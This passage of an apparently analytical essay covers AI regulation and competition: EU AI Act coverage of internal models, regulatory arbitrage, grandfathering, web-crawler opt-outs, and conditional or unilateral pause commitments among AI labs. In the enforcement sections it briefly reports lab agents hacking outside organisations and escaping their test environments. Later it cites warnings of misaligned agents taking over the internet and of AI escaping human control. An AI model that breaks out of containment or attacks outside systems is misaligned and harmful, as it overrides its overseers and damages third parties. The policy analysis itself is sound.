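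When Meta published the models that September, their licence did not permit companies based in the EU to use them. That month, the French developer Mistral released a multimodal model that Europeans could use freely. A company that withholds its product leaves the market to those willing to follow the rules there, which is the opposite of what happens when Alder refuses a sale. No one has measured how many customers Mistral gained.

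### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also use a model for its own work without selling it anywhere. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, as well as models built and used solely for scientific research.

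Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Some lawyers argued that the Act did not apply because the break-ins happened during testing, before the models were on the European market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the view of one of them, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, that it was "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent had been put into service. It also relays an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of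 both companies as soon as that month.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, would apply the Act earlier. A company that starts using a model for its own work in the EU has arguably put it into service, even if no customer sees it. The Act would then apply unless the model's sole purpose was scientific research. It might also cover a model running in California if employees in Europe used its output. On this reading, a developer could still avoid the Act by keeping the model and its output away from staff in Europe.

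The Commission takes a broader view. It told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties begin with the main training run and last until they retire the model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This view is easiest to defend for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, and much harder to defend for one that never leaves the company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus about models still in testing.

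If Scannell is right, the exemption is most valuable to developers whose unreleased models help them do research. They can get ahead with a model that European regulators may not examine, while a developer that releases its model straight away takes on the Act's duties at once. Developers outside the EU's reach can still face other regulation. Pistillo points out that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and several leading developers are based in California.

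### When a strict market sets the standard

Companies that want to sell in a strict market may instead adopt its rules everywhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers that wanted Californian customers had to build cleaner cars, and national standards later moved towards the state's. In Vogel's account, the strict market must be rich and large enough that complying costs producers less than leaving. The rules are also more likely to spread if producers that already comply would gain from having their competitors bound by them, since those producers then have a reason to lobby for the same rules elsewhere.

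The law professor Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012, in which companies follow European rules worldwide although no other government requires it. She gave five conditions, and AI meets them unevenly:

| Bradford's condition | How well it fits AI in the EU |
|---|---|
| A large market | Well. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them wealthy |
| The capacity to enforce rules | Partly. The AI Office gained enforcement powers only in August 2026 |
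| A preference for strict rules | Well for models on sale, less clearly for internal ones |
| Targets that cannot move away | Well for customers, badly for training |
| One standard costs less than several | Well for training and safety tests, badly for features that a company can switch off by country |

Enforcement is still weak. Soares says OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act after its models escaped their test environment in May 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, which includes commitments on safety and security. Developing a separate, less safe model for the rest of the world would save them little, because developers pay for most of a model's testing before deciding where to sell it.

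Vogel's carmakers also differ from AI developers in that an inspector can measure a car's exhaust at the border but may not be able to tell from a finished model whose pictures were used to train it. The EU has tried to solve this by requiring any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, and the Act's preamble extends this to training outside Europe. If the Commission can check compliance, training abroad will no longer help a developer that wants European customers.

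### What banks did, and what AI developers can move

Bank lending shows how strongly loose rules attract business when moving is easy. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) examined money that banks in 26 countries had lent to or invested in 120 others, a total that grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to nearly $34 trillion in 2007. The paper found strong evidence that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. But the relationship was significantly stronger where the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, and the paper concludes that lax rules alone do not attract massive flows.

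This movement is not necessarily harmful. Karolyi concluded this after studying banks that bought banks in other countries, and Waymo's tests in Arizona could be an example from AI.

AI seems to follow the same pattern. Japan has allowed most copying for AI training since 2019, yet the leading American developers stayed in California, where authors and publishers have sued them repeatedly. Investors, specialised staff and business partners are harder to replace than a favourable copyright law. A large data centre also takes years to build and needs a lot of electricity, so its owner considers more than one rule when choosing a location.

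A company may benefit from looser rules elsewhere without moving there. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024), in *AI Regulation*, complain that most writing about AI policy describes ideal rules and overlooks how countries and companies act strategically to protect their interests. Ducey used Arizona's light regulation to recruit Uber. Companies can exploit the same competition between governments by threatening to leave. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. Such a threat is easy to make, and it can weaken a rule for every developer, including those that never meant to leave.

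Activities move most easily when their results can be sent across a border as a file. A company can collect data in one country, train in a second and serve customers in a third. It can also have a non-profit collect the data. Chips are the main constraint on where it trains, and American export rules still apply to American chips abroad. Internal testing falls outside a rule that applies only once a product goes on sale, even if the company doesn't move the testing.

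Customers, headquarters and experienced staff are much harder to move. A developer can leave a market, but it then loses the revenue to rivals that comply. Rules on what a company may sell are therefore harder to escape than rules on how it makes the product. Robotaxis are an extreme case, because the company has to operate where its passengers are. Uber could test in Arizona, but it would still have needed California's permission to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver.

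## Do new rules protect developers that acted before them?

A developer can escape a rule by moving, as Uber did when it left California, or by acting before the rule takes effect. Suppose Birch copies a million websites in 2022, before their owners have thought about AI, while Alder waits to find out what the owners want. A law then requires permission for all further copying. Both companies obey the law, but Birch keeps its collection and Alder can no longer build one like it.

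Grandfathering means exempting products, data or firms that were in place before a rule took effect. It spares their owners a cost, and it also makes what they own more valuable, because competitors now have to pay more to offer the same thing. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains the effect with a simple model of machines that wear out. A firm buys a new machine only if the profits over its *T* years of use cover its price *M*:

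∫₀ᵀ [*N* − *C(t)*] *e*^(−*rt*) d*t* ≥ *M*,

where *N* is the machine's yearly revenue before maintenance, *C(t)* the cost of maintaining it at age *t*, and *r* the interest rate. The firm scraps the machine once maintenance costs as much as the machine brings in.

A rough estimate of the effect ignores interest and assumes that maintenance costs rise by a fixed amount *c* each year. The firm scraps the machine at age *T* = *N*/*c*, when it has earned *cT*²/2 in total. Competition pushes that total down to the price of a new machine, *M*, so *T* = √(2*M*/*c*). If a rule makes new machines 44 percent more expensive, machines stay in use 20 percent longer, for example 36 years instead of 30. Yearly revenue per machine also rises by 20 percent, because firms buy fewer new machines, which raises the price of what they produce. Owners of exempt machines collect that extra revenue without having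 paid for the new equipment. Stavins thinks this helps explain why established firms often want strict standards for newcomers, especially if they have no plans to expand.

### Old power plants and new ones

The best-measured example is American air-pollution law. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, which required anyone building a large coal-fired boiler to get a permit and, in effect, install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers needed neither the permit nor the scrubber unless their owners made a "major modification".

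Lawmakers assumed the old boilers would shut down after about 30 years of use. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 40 percent of those running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Some would have lasted that long even without the exemption, so the paper compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, controlling for their characteristics and for other pollution rules.

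*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The published paper estimates the resulting damage at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion, so the cost to society is much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers last longer.

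The exemption also affected investment. Stavins reviews a study of 1969 to 1983 that found environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent and led firms to delay building new ones. In most of the study's tests, though, older plants did not pollute significantly more. Another study found that chemical companies opened fewer new plants and kept unprofitable old ones running.

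Owners of exempt plants had a reason not to improve them, because a large enough improvement would end the exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports that when the government enforced this rule more strictly, owners spent less on the plants most at risk of losing their exemption. The researchers found no discernible effect on emissions.

How long this effect lasts depends on how long the older products stay in use. Stavins describes a study of American car-emission standards that applied only to new cars. Drivers kept their old cars longer, and carbon monoxide emissions over the first four years were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the standards. By 1990 they were 4.5 percent lower. AI models go out of date faster than cars wear out, and cars wear out much faster than power plants.

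### The EU's deadlines for older AI

The EU AI Act gives older products extra time or exempts them. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone several deadlines, but kept the 2 August 2027 deadline for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The table gives the current dates, from the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and from the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

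| Product | On the European market before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |

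High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

For general-purpose models, the extra time helps developers little. By December 2026 any model that qualified was at least 16 months old, and the leading developers had already replaced theirs with models that must comply in full. Developers also get a longer-lasting benefit because, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission does not expect them to retrain older models, or to make them unlearn material, where that is impossible. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that developers must disclose what information is missing and justify the gap.

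The exemption for high-risk systems is much more like the one for boilers, because it has no end date for private customers. Once a company has lawfully sold a single unit, the exemption covers that whole type and model. Suppose Birch sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027. It can keep selling that system for years without meeting the new requirements. If Alder spends another month testing a similar system and launches it in January 2028, Alder has to meet all of them.

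Birch would lose the exemption if it significantly changed the design. That could discourage improvements, including ones that would make the system fairer or safer, much as owners of old boilers spent less on their plants. Software usually needs frequent updates, so the exemption may not last long, but this depends on how large a change regulators consider significant.

### Who copied the web before it closed

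Models go out of date quickly, but the text used to train them can stay useful much longer. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to trace how 14,000 web domains had changed their rules since 2016. News sites tightened their rules fastest. Among the largest sources of training text, the share of news text fully closed to at least one major crawler rose from 3 percent in 2023 to nearly 45 percent in April 2024.

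Since then, websites have been slower to block AI crawlers. TechnologyChecker, using data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that the share of robots.txt files completely barring OpenAI's GPTBot rose from 7.15 to 8.11 percent in the year from September 2025. The share explicitly allowing it tripled, from 2.51 to 7.69 percent. News publishers are still much stricter than other site owners. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* found that 38.1 percent of about 500 news publishers barred GPTBot, while about half barred no AI crawlers.

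*Web Crawler Restrictions* points out that OpenAI had already trained its flagship model when it first let website owners block its crawler, GPTBot. The study also examined FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. More than 20 percent of the text gathered for it before 2024 came from pages that site owners had barred Common Crawl from collecting by August 2025.

But developers other than OpenAI can also use this old text, because anyone can still download FineWeb-Edu and Common Crawl's archives. A newcomer that ignores later refusals can train on the same pages as the early movers, while one that honours them, as Apertus did, is at a disadvantage. In this case, a developer's willingness to use old copies matters more than when it started.

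Newcomers even have one advantage, because site owners have to list the crawlers they want to exclude and tend to list the famous ones. A little-known developer can therefore obey every robots.txt file and still read pages that OpenAI may not. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's crawlers were barred from 25.9 percent of the text in one sample of major sites, compared with 4.1 percent for Meta's and 4.9 percent for those of Cohere, a smaller developer. IPTC's count shows the same pattern, with 13.4 percent of publishers barring a crawler called DeepSeekBot and 6.3 percent barring one called Grok.

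Judging by Fan and colleagues' results, the early movers' lead in data is probably modest outside specialised fields. It will probably also shrink as the old pages go out of date, unless they can keep collecting new pages after their rivals lose access.

### One crawler for search and AI

Google's search crawler, Googlebot, also supplies AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results. A publisher can use a separate setting, Google-Extended, to keep its pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models, but that setting does not cover AI Overviews. If a publisher blocked Googlebot to keep its articles out of AI Overviews, they would also drop out of Google's search results.

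Few sites are willing to block Google's search crawler, Googlebot. It was barred from just 1.0 percent of the text in Longpre and colleagues' sample. Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reports that its customers block other popular AI crawlers nearly seven times as often. Cloudflare has a stake in this finding because it sells tools for controlling crawlers and wants regulators to make Google split its crawler in two, but few sites block Googlebot in independent counts either.

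Google did not need to break any rules to gain this advantage. Publishers let it crawl their sites because they wanted readers, long before it used their pages to write answers that might make a visit unnecessary. A new AI search company has to ask for access and can offer publishers far fewer readers in return.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) acted first. On 3 June 2026 it required Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their pages in generative AI (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). According to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026), publishers can opt out without losing their search ranking, and Google will offer the new controls worldwide.

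The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 that also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). In the summer of 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new AI search opt-out. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) says the Commission asked whether they planned to use it and what commercial factors influenced that decision. Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026) says the answers may decide whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient.

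Even if opting out doesn't hurt its ranking, a publisher that opts out alone may lose its place in the AI answer to a competitor. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing, so some may already have signed away the right.

### A privacy law that exempted nobody

Established companies can benefit from a new rule even without an exemption. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applied to both old and new companies, but a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many more customers than a small one can.

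*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that provided them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. The market for these services had become 17 percent more concentrated, mainly because websites kept Google's and Facebook's services while dropping those of smaller companies.

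Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Small suppliers may have recovered because they had learned to comply cheaply, or just because websites had concluded that they were unlikely to be fined. The first large fine, €50 million against Google, came only in January 2019.

New companies may have suffered more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. The study mainly compares one store before and after the law, so other changes in the store could explain part of the fall. The data end in 2019, so they don't show whether the number of new apps later recovered.

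The two studies measure different things, and a market can regain its old suppliers but still lack companies that would otherwise have started. For AI, this suggests a common rule can put careful and careless developers on equal terms and still favour large ones over small ones.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies to slow down together and proposed outside monitoring and shared standards. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Critics suspected the leading companies of trying to stop the race while they were ahead.

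*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was doing better than OpenAI at the time and preparing to sell shares. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require the kind of testing that Anthropic already does, so only its rivals would have to change. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a Conversation article in EconoTimes, adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also suggests that a voluntary slowdown might help the leading companies delay stricter laws.

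Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but a proposal can entrench its author's company or make the public safer whatever the author's motives. For example, Stavins notes that environmentalists supported the same strict standards for new factories as established firms that wanted to keep competitors out.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its terms. Suppose one developer is six months behind the leader. If a rule makes both work at half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level instead of six. If the rule instead sets a ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower catches up in six months. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the second case, because in it a firm that is behind races until it catches up with one that is pacing itself.

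The same compliance cost also takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If outside evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 percent. Lawmakers can reduce this difference by applying the most expensive requirements only to the largest developers. The EU already lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million use simpler documentation for high-risk systems.

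The critics' argument is strongest on chips. A developer that cannot buy enough of them cannot catch up, even if a ceiling would allow it to. Amodei's supporters can answer that the limits would apply to countries and companies that refuse to put safety first, but a careful start-up in such a country would also lose its chips. Karpf's argument about testing is weaker as an objection to the rule itself. If the tests are useful, a law that makes Anthropic's rivals run them removes a disadvantage Anthropic had faced, which is what a common rule is meant to do.

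### When an exemption is fair

The usual defence of grandfathering is that governments should not change the rules for those who have already acted under them. Hsu (2006) describes how existing power plants benefited in 1977 from this argument and from the claim that pollution equipment is cheaper to install during construction than afterwards. A Cato Institute commentary argues that such exemptions have no public health justification, because the harm is the same whatever the plant's age, and explains them as a way to reduce political opposition.

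Both of Hsu's reasons apply to some AI rules. A company that copied a public website in 2021 could not have obeyed an opt-out that its owner added in 2023. Removing one site's text from a finished model may require retraining it at enormous cost. But a developer can still protect an old model from theft, monitor its use and report accidents without retraining it, so there is little reason to exempt the developer from rules on those.

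A company that broke a rule already in force also can't rely on the claim that it lacked fair notice. Anthropic downloaded pirated books before any court had ruled on AI training, but piracy was already illegal. The claim is also weak for products launched after lawmakers have published the rule. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, so a company that released a general-purpose model in July 2025 had almost a year's notice of the coming obligations.

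An exemption does less damage if it ends on a fixed date, as the one for general-purpose models does. Governments can also compensate owners without rewarding them for keeping old equipment. When the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, it gave existing power plants free permits based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving the permits even after closing a plant, so Bialek and colleagues think the free permits probably had no effect on when plants closed.

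## Can a promise of restraint depend on what rivals do?

A developer that fears losing ground by holding back can make a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that applies only while its rivals meet stated conditions, such as holding back too. Anthropic gave up its earlier pledge to pause partly because careless rivals might continue development while it paused. A conditional commitment avoids that problem because it lapses if rivals continue.

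A conditional promise can fail because of how it is worded. Suppose Alder promises to pause once Birch has paused, and Birch promises to pause once Alder has. Neither will pause, even if both are sincere. An assurance contract avoids this deadlock. Each party signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. It then binds all of them at once, so nobody has to pause first.

### Why three rivals would all sign

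Suppose Alder, Birch and a third developer, Cedar, are equally strong. The invented numbers in the table show how well each developer does, counting both its profits and its own interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

| Rivals that pause | Payoff from racing | Payoff from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| One | 14 | 8 |
| Both | 18 | 15 |

All three would rather pause together and get 15 each than race together and get 10 each. But each gets more by racing, whatever the others do, so without an agreement they all race.

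Now suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar can sign a contract that takes effect only if all three sign. If Birch or Cedar refuses, Alder gets 10 whether it signs or not. If both sign, Alder gets 15 by signing and 10 by refusing. Signing can therefore help Alder and cannot hurt it, and the same is true of Birch and Cedar. Alder can no longer get 18 by racing while the others pause, because its refusal would free them to race too.

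This works only if each signature is necessary. If two were enough, Alder could collect 18 by letting Birch and Cedar bind themselves. Birch and Cedar would then get 8 each, less than they get by racing, so they would not sign either. A pact between two developers makes sense only if it is worth more to them than a general race. If the 8 in the table were 11, for example because the third developer was too far behind to exploit the pause, the other two would gain by pausing on their own.

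Signing also has to be nearly free. Suppose Alder loses 1 to legal fees and awkward publicity by signing, even if the contract never takes effect. It gains 5 if the contract does take effect, so it should sign only if there is more than a 20 percent chance that both rivals will. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to sign, each must be at least 45 percent likely to do so. The loss could be much larger if competition law forbids rivals to agree on a slower pace.

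After all three have signed the contract, any of them could still gain 3 by racing in secret. The deterrence condition therefore requires the chance of being caught times the penalty to exceed 3.

Some of the best-known advocates of a pause want it to depend on whether rivals also stop. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop so that none falls behind by agreeing. It also quotes David Krueger, who would start with a conditional pause agreed by company leaders and then seek one between the United States and China.

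*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a different trigger. All frontier developers would pause certain work whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and would resume after analysing the danger and taking precautions. A developer could then report an alarming test result without giving its rivals an advantage, since they would have to pause too.

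### Anthropic's three conditional promises

Anthropic has unilaterally made conditional commitments in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

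| Situation | Evidence that triggers the promise | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
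| A competitor adopts a better measure | Strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

The promise about leading ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so it can produce a delay only about as long as that lead. One of its two conditions may already be met, since the company announced in November that it had reached its threshold for automated research. The other requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and public results suggest that some are. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another.

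The promise about strong safeguards is the closest to an assurance contract. A competitor that invests in safety, and can prove it, has some reason to expect that Anthropic will do the same. But the promise requires strong safeguards at every competitor near the frontier, so one competitor without them releases Anthropic from it. It also has the same flaw as Alder's and Birch's promises. If every developer copied this clause and none yet had strong safeguards, none would have to do anything.

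The promise about better measures is the least demanding for Anthropic, because it covers only improvements that impose no more of a burden than a competitor has already accepted. It could still spread easy precautions quickly.

None of the three covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such a race, but it does not promise to. It may go ahead even if a major reason is that other companies' systems make the world dangerous anyway. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive.

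Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgment. Its competitors can't see whether Anthropic privately thinks it has a significant lead, so they have less reason to rely on these promises than on a signed contract, which they can see.

### What Anthropic will do alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for others, but left limits on the speed of progress to industry-wide coordination.

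His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went slightly further. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these waits would postpone the full automation of AI research. The estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works and whose worked example Gan used. The median delay is about two months for a wait of 60 to 90 days and about two weeks for a 14-day wait applied throughout, but the ranges are very wide. Anthropic is therefore offering alone roughly a quarter of the delay it would support as a common rule. Lifland also found that delaying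 one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone full automation by only two or three days.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic believes about the technology, not on what rivals do, but only Anthropic can say when its beliefs have changed.

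### The case for stopping first

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay that set off a long argument about whether companies should stop without waiting for their rivals. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander uses it for the view that companies worried about alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values, must stop building more powerful systems even if others continue, that employees should resign, and that countries should restrict AI unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before attacking the essay.

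*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If no global pause happens, he wants those companies to have as long a lead as possible. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) sets out how that would work. The companies would race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerously powerful, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

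In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander criticized a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's alternative, one leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training.

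This is also a conditional commitment, but the company accepts a disadvantage before it knows whether the condition will hold. The disadvantage is limited, however. By the formula in Gan's model, a developer that fell three months behind two evenly matched rivals would have about a 29 percent chance of winning the market, compared with 33 percent if it had kept up. The developer might recover some of that loss by moving researchers to products.

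Alexander considers it easier to ask a company to promise to pause only after others agree than to ask it to pause now, but Irving disagrees. To keep such a promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies don't usually do. Pausing now requires only its own decision. Appendix A supports Irving here, since Anthropic expects to be unsure whether its own conditions hold. But a limited pause only postpones the problem, because the company must eventually judge whether its rivals have followed.

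Critics also doubt that a company could pause and then resume from the same position. Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed of development. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), finds this fear baffling because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

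The worry about investment seems stronger for a long pause across the industry than for a pause of a few months at one company. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and resumed within about two weeks each time. A company that told investors its pause might last much longer could find it harder to raise money.

### How much lead is there to lose?

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues against a pause on competitive grounds. Monitoring and delays are expensive, so he thinks a company can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead over its rivals. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause today would waste the lead. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, which opens with an advertisement for jobs there,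 but Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

This argument depends almost entirely on the size of the lead and on when the danger arrives. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), another LessWrong post, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for alignment work when it matters most. If so, Decker is right that a pause would soon use up the lead. But the lead would also leave time for very little of the careful work he wants to protect, and Alexander's plan would end in a few weeks of hurried safety research. On timing, Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Decker would call that a mess rather than an extinction, but it is a reason to want precautions sooner.

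If Anthropic and OpenAI paused together, the small gap between them would no longer matter, and they could wait until the nearest developer outside the agreement caught up. This gives Alexander's second choice an advantage over either company pausing alone.

Lifland doubts that even this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This is Irving's limited pause applied to a country, and it has the same weakness, because a country with a short lead can't wait long for its rival to answer.

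### Would rivals notice, and would they follow?

Decker's argument applies whether or not anyone can see the pause. A company that pauses in secret loses as much time as one that pauses publicly, and gives its rivals no reason to join it. Irving's proposal works only if rivals know about the pause and believe it is real.

A company can announce that it has stopped training large models while its researchers continue to look for better methods. Irving would let the company define the pause around its own teams and projects, because such a pause is much easier to begin. It is also harder for outsiders to compare with what other companies are doing. Irving expects the company to strengthen its definition over time by working with others. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, so Anthropic's decision to admit them could make a later pause more believable.

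Rivals may also see a pause and ignore it. Anthropic knew about OpenAI's August pause and kept going. This is a weak test of Irving's proposal, since OpenAI was mainly repairing its own security, but it shows that publicity alone is not enough. Rivals' responses may depend on their expectations, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a company that wants others to follow would do well to say in advance how long it will wait and what would count as following.

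The difficulty is greater between countries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one side alone fails for game-theoretic reasons, then discusses ways to check what the other side is doing.

### Duties that do not depend on rivals

Some critics of Alexander think rivals' behaviour is irrelevant. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally". He calculates that if AI were six model generations from escaping human control, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay the escape by only 84 days.

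That duty does not depend on the size of the lead or on whether others can see a pause. But a duty to delay disaster does depend on whether stopping would delay it. If a more careless company would cause the same disaster just as soon, the duty gives Anthropic no reason to stop. A duty not to take part in building something so dangerous would still apply, just as a person may refuse to commit a crime that someone else is certain to commit.

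Pace and Alexander argue about this through analogies. Alexander compares stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs, or to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace imagines a country that stockpiles enough weapons to end human life because it wants to seize power before a worse country does, and asks whether anyone should reward it. The better side protects people by staying armed in Alexander's examples, while in Pace's its weapons threaten everyone as much as its enemy's do. The analogies therefore rest on different answers to the factual question of how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be.

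Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the people building AI, who he thinks need a very good reason to continue with something that might kill everyone. But he accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes come from making the best of a race, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. Alexander fears that calls to stop would remove careful people and companies from the race and leave the rest to win. Mowshowitz thinks extreme calls could do that, but expects more moderate ones to help even if the race continues, partly because people who resign and explain why attract attention.

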